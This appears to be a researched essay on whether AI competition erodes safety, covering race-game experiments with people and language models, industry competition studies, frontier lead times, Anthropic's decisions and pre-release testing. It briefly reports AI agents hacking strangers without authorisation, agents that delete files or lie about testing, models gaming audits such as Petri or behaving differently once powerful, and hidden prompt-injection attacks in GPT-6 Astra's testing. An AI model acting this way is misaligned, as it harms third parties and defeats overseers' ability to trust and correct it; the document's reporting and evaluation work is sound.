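At the highest risk, two careful players could expect more than eight times the payoff of two reckless ones, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but the players were not. The researchers also measured each player's general appetite for risk beforehand with a choice of gambles, and it did not predict behaviour in the race.

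The rival's previous move was a much better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just done so, enough to raise an even chance to about 70 percent. Part of this effect may come from pairs in which both players happened to be reckless. When the researchers controlled for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the estimate fell by more than half and just missed statistical significance.

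Domingos and Han also conclude that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, while players who were ahead chose it less often. The leaders' behavior matters most for whether a cautious developer can stay in front, but the evidence about it is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

Neither player in this game had a head start, so a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than its rival, and the more careful player was never in front. But a player who was one step ahead could give up part of that lead to be safe. It could choose Safe while its rival chose Unsafe and still be half a step in front.

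Leaders became more careful mainly when their rivals were also careful. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. If only the rival had chosen Unsafe, the size of the lead made almost no difference. If the leader had just chosen Unsafe, each extra step appeared to raise the odds by about a fifth. A simpler analysis that averaged over these situations found no reliable effect of position.

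Even the reduction of a quarter is borderline, because it is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the results need a new test. If they hold up, they fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader slows down if it expects its rival to hold back too.

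Players who always chose Safe were also easy to beat, because a rival could choose Unsafe once and Safe for the rest of the race, and win by half a step with very little risk.

The players were strangers competing for a few pounds in a study that took about 20 minutes, so they may have taken the risk less seriously than an executive who fears a catastrophe. The setback also hurt only the winner. Players might have chosen Unsafe even more often if the danger had been shared, since shared danger gives rivals an extra reason to overtake in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

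### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven commercial language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. They compared the models with the people in the original experiment over the first five rounds.

People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average.

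Individual people differed from each other far more than separate runs of most models did. The researchers identified eleven common patterns in the move-by-move records, and the human players showed all of them. Every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of the patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano also resembled people only superficially, since about half of its records fitted none of the patterns.

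Some models' choices depended much more on the setback risk than people's did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100 percent Unsafe to 54 percent over the same range, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 percent.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last, which matches the pattern that Domingos and Han describe. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because models that often chose Unsafe were more likely to end up in front. The same effect complicates any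 comparison of people who are ahead with people who are behind.

That description of the executive mattered more than position. Changing it from the most cautious to the least cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models were about as careful as they were prompted to be, so the results are poor evidence of how competition alone would affect them.

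It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A model may therefore make plausible moves without correctly tracking who is winning.

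### Scientists racing to publish

Real organisations have more at stake than players in a game, but researchers can rarely measure how carefully those organisations work. Structural biology is an exception. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so researchers can measure whether rushed projects produce worse structures.

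Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to study how competition affects quality. They estimated how important each project looked at the outset by predicting its citations from facts such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Hill and Stein found that more promising projects attracted more competition. About 10 percent involved a race between teams working on the same protein structure, compared with 6 percent of less promising projects. Researchers finished the more promising projects about two and a half months sooner, when a typical project took 1.8 years, but the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality was still about half a standard deviation lower when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist,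 so careless scientists choosing the most exciting proteins does not fully explain the drop.

Because important proteins might be harder to work on, Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, a rough guide to difficulty. The effect on quality shrank by only about a tenth. They also used publicly funded structural genomics groups as a comparison. These groups aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and cared much less about publishing first. Only 19 percent of their structures appeared in a journal article, compared with 83 percent of everyone else's.

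Structural genomics groups and other researchers did work of similar quality on unpromising proteins, but the gap between them was wider on promising ones. Hill and Stein subtract the pattern in the structural genomics groups from the pattern among other researchers and attribute the remaining quality loss, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this estimate cautious because the structural genomics groups may have felt some competitive pressure too.

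A survey experiment supports their interpretation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others read that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and planned fewer checks before submitting. These are stated intentions, but the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so differences in project difficulty can't explain the result.

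Scientists hurried even though second place was still worth a good deal. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023) that the losers of these races received less attention than the winners but were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. A developer might therefore cut back on safety work even if it doesn't believe that the first company to build very powerful AI will win everything.

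Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive was founded in 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. The field could still repair the damage afterwards, but an AI developer whose system caused a catastrophe might not be able to.

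### Inspectors who passed more cars

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by being lenient, which is illegal. Failing a car may also lose a garage thousands of dollars of repair work from the same driver.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. After adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage, the researchers found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, this means that each extra competitor led to a pass for about one in a hundred cars that would otherwise have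 failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

Garages close together could differ from isolated ones in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues checked whether competition explained the increase in pass rates. Some test centres inspected only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby. The effect was also close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

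The clearest evidence comes from a change in the testing rules that made it harder for mechanics to hide faults in cars built in 2001 or later. Mechanics could often hide a fault in an older car by clearing its computer. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the pass rate of newer ones. Making the test harder to cheat on seems to have prevented most of the leniency caused by competition, even though garages still wanted to keep their customers.

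New garages reacted most strongly to competition, with pass rates rising about four times as much per nearby rival as at established garages. New garages with no rivals nearby, however, were stricter than average. New garages could not attract customers with an introductory discount, and most of those that failed did so within two years. If AI developers behave similarly, newcomers trying to win business from the leaders would face the greatest pressure to cut corners.

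Some garages were strict even with rivals nearby. Of the garages with at least one nearby rival, 9.1 percent were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 10.9 percent of those with none. A business could therefore stay strict in a competitive market, though the study doesn't show whether strict garages kept up with their rivals in sales. It also measures strictness by the share of cars that passed, which depends partly on which cars each garage tested.

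### Hospitals that saved more lives

Competition can also improve quality. In 2006, England's National Health Service introduced fixed prices for treatment and let every patient choose from five hospitals, with information on the quality and timeliness of each hospital's care. Until then, local agencies had bargained with hospitals over price and doctors had sent patients to whichever hospitals were available, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*.

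*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared hospitals before and after the reform. Some had many potential competitors nearby and others had few, so the same national policy increased competition much more in some places than in others. If competition mattered, outcomes should have improved more where patients had a realistic choice. This approach, called difference-in-differences, removes any improvement that happened everywhere at once.

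Gaynor and colleagues studied 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 patient discharges a year. Where competition was more feasible, patients became less likely to die and spent less time in hospital, and their treatment cost no more. They therefore concluded that competition saved lives, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple race to the bottom.

An earlier reform of the same health service had apparently done harm. During the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from the bodies that paid for care, and *Competition and Quality*, by Burgess, Gossage and Propper, found that more competition was associated with higher death rates after heart attacks. Prices were negotiable then, so a hospital could win business by being cheaper. After 2006 it could no longer do that, and patients had more information to help them choose a good hospital. Because both things changed, comparing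 the two periods can't show which mattered more.

The finding that competition saved lives is also disputed. A commentary published by The Health Foundation, a British charity, argued that studies of the 2006 reform exaggerated the benefits because they relied on routine administrative records. These studies assumed that hospitals identify heart attacks consistently and that statistical adjustments remove differences in how ill patients are on arrival. It allowed that competition might have had a marginal benefit. Even on that view, the reform did not produce the decline in quality seen in structural biology and car inspection.

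### Why the results differed

New York's garages and England's hospitals both competed at fixed prices, but quality fell at the garages and rose at the hospitals, largely because their customers wanted different things. Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests, and almost all of the extra pollution harms other people, whereas patients want good treatment and suffer personally from bad care.

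| | What earned business or credit | Who mainly bore the cost of poor quality | Reward for being first | Effect of competition on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | An important result, published early | Later researchers | Moderate | Fell |
| Car inspections | A pass | The public | None | Fell |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Good, timely care | Patients | None | Rose |

For competition to improve quality, buyers must also be able to tell good work from bad. The 2006 hospital reform gave patients information that helped them do this. But making quality visible is not always enough. In structural biology, anyone could look up how well a published structure fitted the data, yet scientists still rushed because they got more credit for publishing a rough result early than for taking longer to produce a careful one.

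An AI developer faces versions of all three situations. Companies that use a coding assistant suffer when it makes mistakes and can switch to a better one, so competition should make it more reliable, just as it seems to have improved hospital care. A safeguard that stops a model from helping someone build a weapon is more like an emissions test, because it mainly protects outsiders. Customers whose harmless requests it blocks by mistake may prefer a less strict model. If an early release also wins attention and customers, the developer has the same reason to hurry as the structural biologist. Competition could therefore make a company's products steadily more reliable while weakening its protection against catastrophe.

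This complicates the race to the top, because competition for customers is unlikely to spread safeguards that mainly protect outsiders. A cautious leader would have to spread those some other way, such as through recruitment. None of these industry studies tests whether recruitment has that effect.

The organisations that stayed careful in these studies were largely shielded from competitive pressure. The structural genomics groups had public funding and a mission that did not depend on publishing first, and the test centres that ignored nearby competition had no outside customers. A company that has to win customers and investors to stay at the frontier doesn't have that protection, whatever its founders intended.

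But these results are averages over thousands of projects and garages, so they may be a poor guide to the few companies at the AI frontier. Those companies can also talk to each other, make public promises and ask governments for rules, while players in the race game could only choose Safe or Unsafe.

The more serious gap is that no competitor in these studies was in the position of Karnofsky's Magma, with a long lead built through better technology, some of it given up for safety and the rest to defend. Leaders in the race game had got ahead by taking more risks than their rivals. Hospitals and garages were not racing to finish first. Hill and Stein measured how projects turned out, but did not track which team was ahead along the way.

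## How long leads last and what caution costs commercially

Karnofsky's Magma needs a lead of at least six months, so it matters how long real leads have lasted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

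### How soon rivals catch up

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest stay at the top, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counted 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

That count overstates how often companies overtook each other. In Epoch's scores, only nine of the 17 changes put a different company in front. In the other eight, OpenAI beat one of its own models.

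A developer that wants to use its lead to move more cautiously needs to know how long a rival will take to match its best model. The table below shows how long this has taken, based on Epoch's scores for every model that took first place between January 2025 and April 2026.

| Leading model | Released | First rival to match its score | Days until matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 16 |
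| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 10 June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 161 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 |
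| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

The median lead is a little over three months, about half of Magma's minimum. Only o3 stayed ahead for more than six months, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after twelve weeks.

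The scores are also too imprecise to rank closely matched models. Epoch's 90 percent range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 159 to 165, so the score could be off by around three points either way, which is two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress, which is better described as a tie.

Fable 5 still had the highest score when Epoch drew its data on 1 September. OpenAI then took the lead with GPT-6 Astra, which was two points ahead of Anthropic's updated Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was three points behind it in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By late October, Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch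 Brief*). A month later, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at about 174, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

The companies are at least as close on other measures. The Arena leaderboard computes chess-style ratings from people's choices between two models' answers. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of each other in March 2026 (Stanford HAI, 2026). Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI implies that people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time. OpenAI ranked fourth on Arena that month but first on Epoch's list.

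Amodei gives a similar estimate in his November essay, writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong). This fits the top two or three companies, but it fits the others less well. In August 2026 the best models from Google, xAI and Meta scored between 155 and 157, a level OpenAI had passed by early March. Google closed most of that gap within about two months, so a company can fall five months behind and recover.

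### How far behind China is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. More recent scores are in line with this. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored above the US leader of early February and below the US leader of early March, so it was about five months behind. It also scored slightly higher than any of the August models from Google, xAI and Meta, which means the third-placed American company was then no closer to the front than the best Chinese one.

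Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, which makes it hard to withdraw a dangerous one. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report a gap of six to seven months. Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched its Mythos models at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had models of that class, and four months after it made them generally available.

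Amodei's figure for China is also "rarely more than 6–12 months," and these measurements support it. US officials often argue that the US can't pause because China won't. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making this argument in September 2026: "We can't pause." A joint six-week pause by all the American companies would use up about a fifth of the average Chinese lag. A pause of a year or two, which Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, would use up all of it unless China slowed down too.

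A leader might be able to lengthen its lead without moving any faster. One commenter on the LessWrong post thinks Chinese companies are falling further behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder to train a rival model on their models' answers. This is a guess, but if it is right, better security would give a careful company more time.

### Leads that outsiders can't see

These comparisons leave out unreleased models, which can make a large difference. OpenAI held first place on Epoch's index from December 2025 until June 2026. For the last four of those months, Anthropic had Mythos-class models that it had not made generally available, and it took first place when it did so in June. Anthropic may therefore have been ahead in the spring, when public rankings placed it second.

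OpenAI also has stronger models than those it has released. In September it revealed that an unreleased model, stronger than Astra, had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an internal measure of how well each OpenAI model predicts the next piece of text, where a lower score is better. As Parekh reads the chart, GPT-6 Astra scores about 0.78, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra 0.76 and an unreleased model 0.73, so the improvement from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model is larger than the one between the two public models. But each company measures this on its own data, so the scores don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the better unreleased model.

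Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't help a company build its next one, such as training filters against misuse, arranging secure access through cloud providers and dealing with lawyers. A company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first has less and less reason to do that work. Parekh summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models.

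In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous LessWrong essay, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Only two of the ten leads in the table were that short, both of them Google's, so the estimate is pessimistic by the standards of 2025 and early 2026. It is easier to defend after November's tie. But CA23 is predicting the lead in internal models at a future point, which public scores can't confirm or refute.

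Months may also be becoming a poor measure of a lead, because a three-month lead covers a larger difference in capability when progress speeds up. Extending Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, gives a frontier score of about 169 for late November, five points below the actual score. Some of this gap may come from revisions, since Epoch recalculates old scores when it adds new tests and GPT-5.2 Pro's score rose from 152 to 155. If the rest reflects faster progress, a leader that pauses for a month gives up more capability than it would have a year earlier, but it also starts with a larger capability lead.

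In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development where necessary "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quoted this wording as an example of companies relaxing their rules under competition. Because the race is so close, the exception could apply much of the time. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether its lead is significant, with only partial knowledge of what its rivals are holding back.

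### The dispute with the Pentagon

If leads are short, the D/e result implies that a developer can't slow down much for the sake of caution and still stay in front. But some precautions reduce revenue without slowing development, and a profitable company may be able to give up a good deal of revenue.

The clearest test came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios reported that the Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk. The label could do more damage than the lost government work, since businesses that sell to the Pentagon have reason to avoid a supplier it distrusts. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. It said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, though critics thought its agreement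 left the military a lot of room, including to surveil US citizens.

In the days after the refusal, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts. Axios took this as a sign that putting competitive power ahead of safety may not win over consumers.

The refusal cost Anthropic business and won it some customers, but the loss and the gain are hard to compare. A top chart position reflects a few days of downloads by individuals, many of whom will never pay, while a government customer can bring in revenue for years. It is also unclear how many people downloaded Claude because they agreed with Anthropic's position and how many had just seen it in the news.

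This kind of caution was also unusually easy to explain, because anyone can understand a company refusing to help build autonomous weapons. Few people would download an app because its maker had spent another month testing for sabotage, so the surge isn't evidence that consumers would reward the slower, more technical work that Magma does with its lead.

Anthropic's refusal also did not restrain the military for long, because OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the military. Anthropic kept its models out of uses it objected to and suffered consequences for doing so. Whether that made the world safer depends on which uses OpenAI's agreement rules out.

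### Nine criticisms and nine decisions

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, challenged Anthropic's claim to be a cautious company. A leaked draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress prompted the challenge. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's nine criticisms, four of which are about speed. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on using AI to accelerate its research, and reports that Claude now leads 26 percent of its AI development tasks.

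Calvin's other points concern rules and conduct:

- Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.
- It was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally.
- In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, it blamed incidents in which Claude hacked strangers on a misconfiguration.
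- It commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place."
- Its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

In a long reply on X, Amodei called the first four items ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He defended the changes to the safety policy and the compliance framework as necessary flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three matters better. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he mainly answered with his own list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Amodei thinks they far outweigh Calvin's list.

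Outsiders can check some of these costs and not others.

| Decision | What outsiders can check | What Anthropic gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back Mythos-class models | The June release, though not how good the models were in February | Part of its lead |
| Strict biological safeguards | Which requests the models refuse | Sales, of unknown size |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | The refusal, the label and OpenAI's deal | Government business |
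| Turning away firms controlled from China | The policy, but not who would have bought | Sales, of unknown size |
| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | The gift | Stock worth about $60 billion at its late-November market value |
| Backing SB 53, California's AI safety law | Its public support | Political goodwill |
| Backing export controls | Its public support | Political goodwill |
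| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | The essay | Political goodwill |
| Publishing detailed risk reports and model documentation | The documents | Staff time and some good publicity |

The gift of stock is the only item whose cost anyone can calculate, and it has the least to do with how Anthropic builds AI. It takes wealth from the company's owners without delaying a model or restricting its use. It resembles the profit-sharing pledges in Bova and colleagues' model, though 5 percent of the stock is far below the 63 percent of profits in the earlier example.

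Some of the decisions may also have helped Anthropic. Export controls, for instance, can hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei acknowledges that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every decision. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions came at substantial cost and doesn't regard any of them as a scheme. But he thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons, which the public can't always see.

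Anthropic's biological safeguards are among the more convincing examples of caution with a commercial cost, because competitors' behaviour supports the claim, if Amodei describes it correctly. He says that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He also says that the company tightened them after trials gave worrying results about how much its models could help with biological weapons, and that it has blocked possible attempts at such misuse. Customers could confirm the sales pitches, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how many contracts it has lost as a result.

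Anthropic mostly gave up revenue, money or goodwill in the decisions listed, and only the Mythos delay lost it time against its rivals. Amodei wrote that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Calvin's first four points are all about going faster. Both lists can be accurate, and together they describe a company that restricts how people use its models and accepts some losses as a result, while building the next ones as fast as it can.

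Amodei doesn't see that as a contradiction, because he thinks the race to the top works better when the safety-focused company is in front. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, is more critical of this reasoning. He argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. A company that thinks the world is safer with it in front can count nearly any commercial success as a gain for safety. Decisions like the Mythos delay, where commercial success and caution conflict, are therefore much better evidence of a commitment to safety than growth is.

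### What the listing adds

Caution has not kept Anthropic small. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, writes that the company was slow to be taken seriously as a business because it looked like a more cautious and less commercial version of OpenAI. Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering ever. Parekh put its annualised revenue at $81 billion, compared with about $70 billion for OpenAI. Parekh also put its market value a week after the listing at about $1.2 trillion, close to OpenAI's last private valuation of $1.25 trillion.

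Anthropic earned that revenue although OpenAI had the top public score for most of the previous two years. Evidently, not all customers leave for whichever model is a few points ahead. Anthropic's strength in software engineering may explain part of this, as may the time and effort a business needs to switch suppliers. A developer seems able to spend a few weeks, or even a few months, in second place without losing its market. This is the best commercial evidence that a developer can be cautious and still lead. The evidence is limited because, as far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic was behind for most of that time because OpenAI's models were better, rather than because Anthropic was being careful.

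The same figures show why slowing down could become harder. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $895 billion, and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. Anthropic's total is eleven times its annualised revenue. The payments will stretch over years, but the company can meet them only if it keeps growing very quickly. Because it has to keep finding customers for that computing power, it has less room than a company with low fixed costs to delay a product and earn less for a while.

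Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. They can therefore defend a costly delay more easily than the directors of an ordinary company could. But Anthropic must still pay its suppliers, and shareholders can still sell if a delay disappoints them. Employees who own stock can also now see, on any trading day, how the share price responds to a cautious decision. Anthropic has been a public company for only a few weeks, so there is no record yet of how it behaves under this pressure.

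### The safety that customers pay for

Customers want some kinds of safety work, so that work doesn't need protection from commercial pressure. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has pushed companies toward better-behaved models. A developer in a hurry to release a model also has a reason to invest in fast ways to find its flaws.

Rinehart's main example is Petri, an automated auditor. It puts a model through long, realistic scenarios to try to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage or help with misuse. A second AI model then scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says Petri gave the company its first measure of alignment that it could improve step by step. Models behaved much better on this measure by the end of 2025, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

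The commercial logic is the same as for the coding assistants in the previous section, and it should get stronger as AI systems work longer without supervision. A business that leaves an agent running overnight suffers if the agent deletes the wrong files or lies about having tested its work.

Rinehart says, however, that xAI was "a different story altogether," even though it competed for many of the same customers as the other three. Competition alone therefore can't explain why those three improved. Their own priorities, or their employees', may have mattered more.

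A model can also behave well in an audit without being safe. A developer that keeps adjusting a model until its Petri score improves may end up with one that behaves well mainly in scenarios like Petri's. Karnofsky worried about a model that changes its behaviour once it has real power. Customers can't test for that, so they can't pay extra to avoid it. Rinehart concedes that the improvement may not continue when models become much more capable.

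The market can penalize caution in the case of biological safeguards. Suppose a strict filter wrongly blocks one in a hundred requests from a drug company and reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by one in 100,000. The company's scientists will run into blocked requests every week but will never be able to observe the reduction in risk, so a rival with a looser filter can offer them a product that is better in every way they notice.

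A bad enough incident can change what customers notice. In September 2026, after AI agents had carried out a series of unauthorised hacks, Fortune (2026) described two leading companies as competing to show which was more attuned to safety. Both had paused some training, but according to Fortune, neither wanted to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable model. The hacks made differences in AI agents' safety easier to see, roughly as published information did for the quality of English hospitals. For the most serious risks, such as an engineered pandemic, there may be no visible incident before the catastrophe.

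## How much time developers give to safety testing

Developers and outside testers sometimes publish how long they tested a model before its release. Each extra week of testing gives rivals another week to launch first, so testing times are one way to check whether competition makes developers less careful.

Before a release, a developer tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. It runs some of these tests on a version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal could hide what the model can do. Other testers try to get past the safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests, covers 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan hid in material the model had to read. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded an estimated 8.5 percent of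 the time, compared with 27 percent against the previous model. Developers now also look for deception and sabotage by the model itself.

Outside evaluators add a check on the developer's own work. They include METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own; Apollo Research, which specialises in deception; and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Black-box access lets evaluators only send the model requests and read its output, while white-box access also lets them examine its internal workings and retrain it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least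 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Calendar time is a rough measure of safety testing because it leaves out how many people and computers are at work. It still matters because some steps have to happen in order. Testers have to notice something odd before they can design a test for it, and the developer has to fix a problem before anyone can test the fix. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) adds that more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together.

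### From six months to a few days

According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. The Financial Times later put the testing at six months. OpenAI had no close rival at the time, so the longest testing period on record coincided with the longest lead, as the formal models would predict. But the testing may also have taken longer because GPT-4 was an unfamiliar kind of system and its testers had to work out what to look for.

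METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023. METR then seems to have had no special access for some time, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Staff said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. Outside red-teamers had been working with versions of GPT-4o since early March, so testing as a whole took much longer than a week.

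The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3. People involved described less thorough tests and too few resources, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester called the approach "reckless," according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

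METR had more time than some other testers. It spent three weeks testing o3, compared with a few days on OpenAI's o1-preview the year before.

### Reports that came after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card, the document that covers safety tests, in mid-April. Google said that it considered the first release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. By the time the card appeared, OpenAI's o3 was matching Gemini on Epoch's index, so Google had spent nearly all its time in first place without a published safety report for the model. Also in April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

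xAI went further in July 2025, when it launched Grok 4, which it called the world's most capable model, without a safety report. Researchers at rival companies criticised the omission in public. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch.

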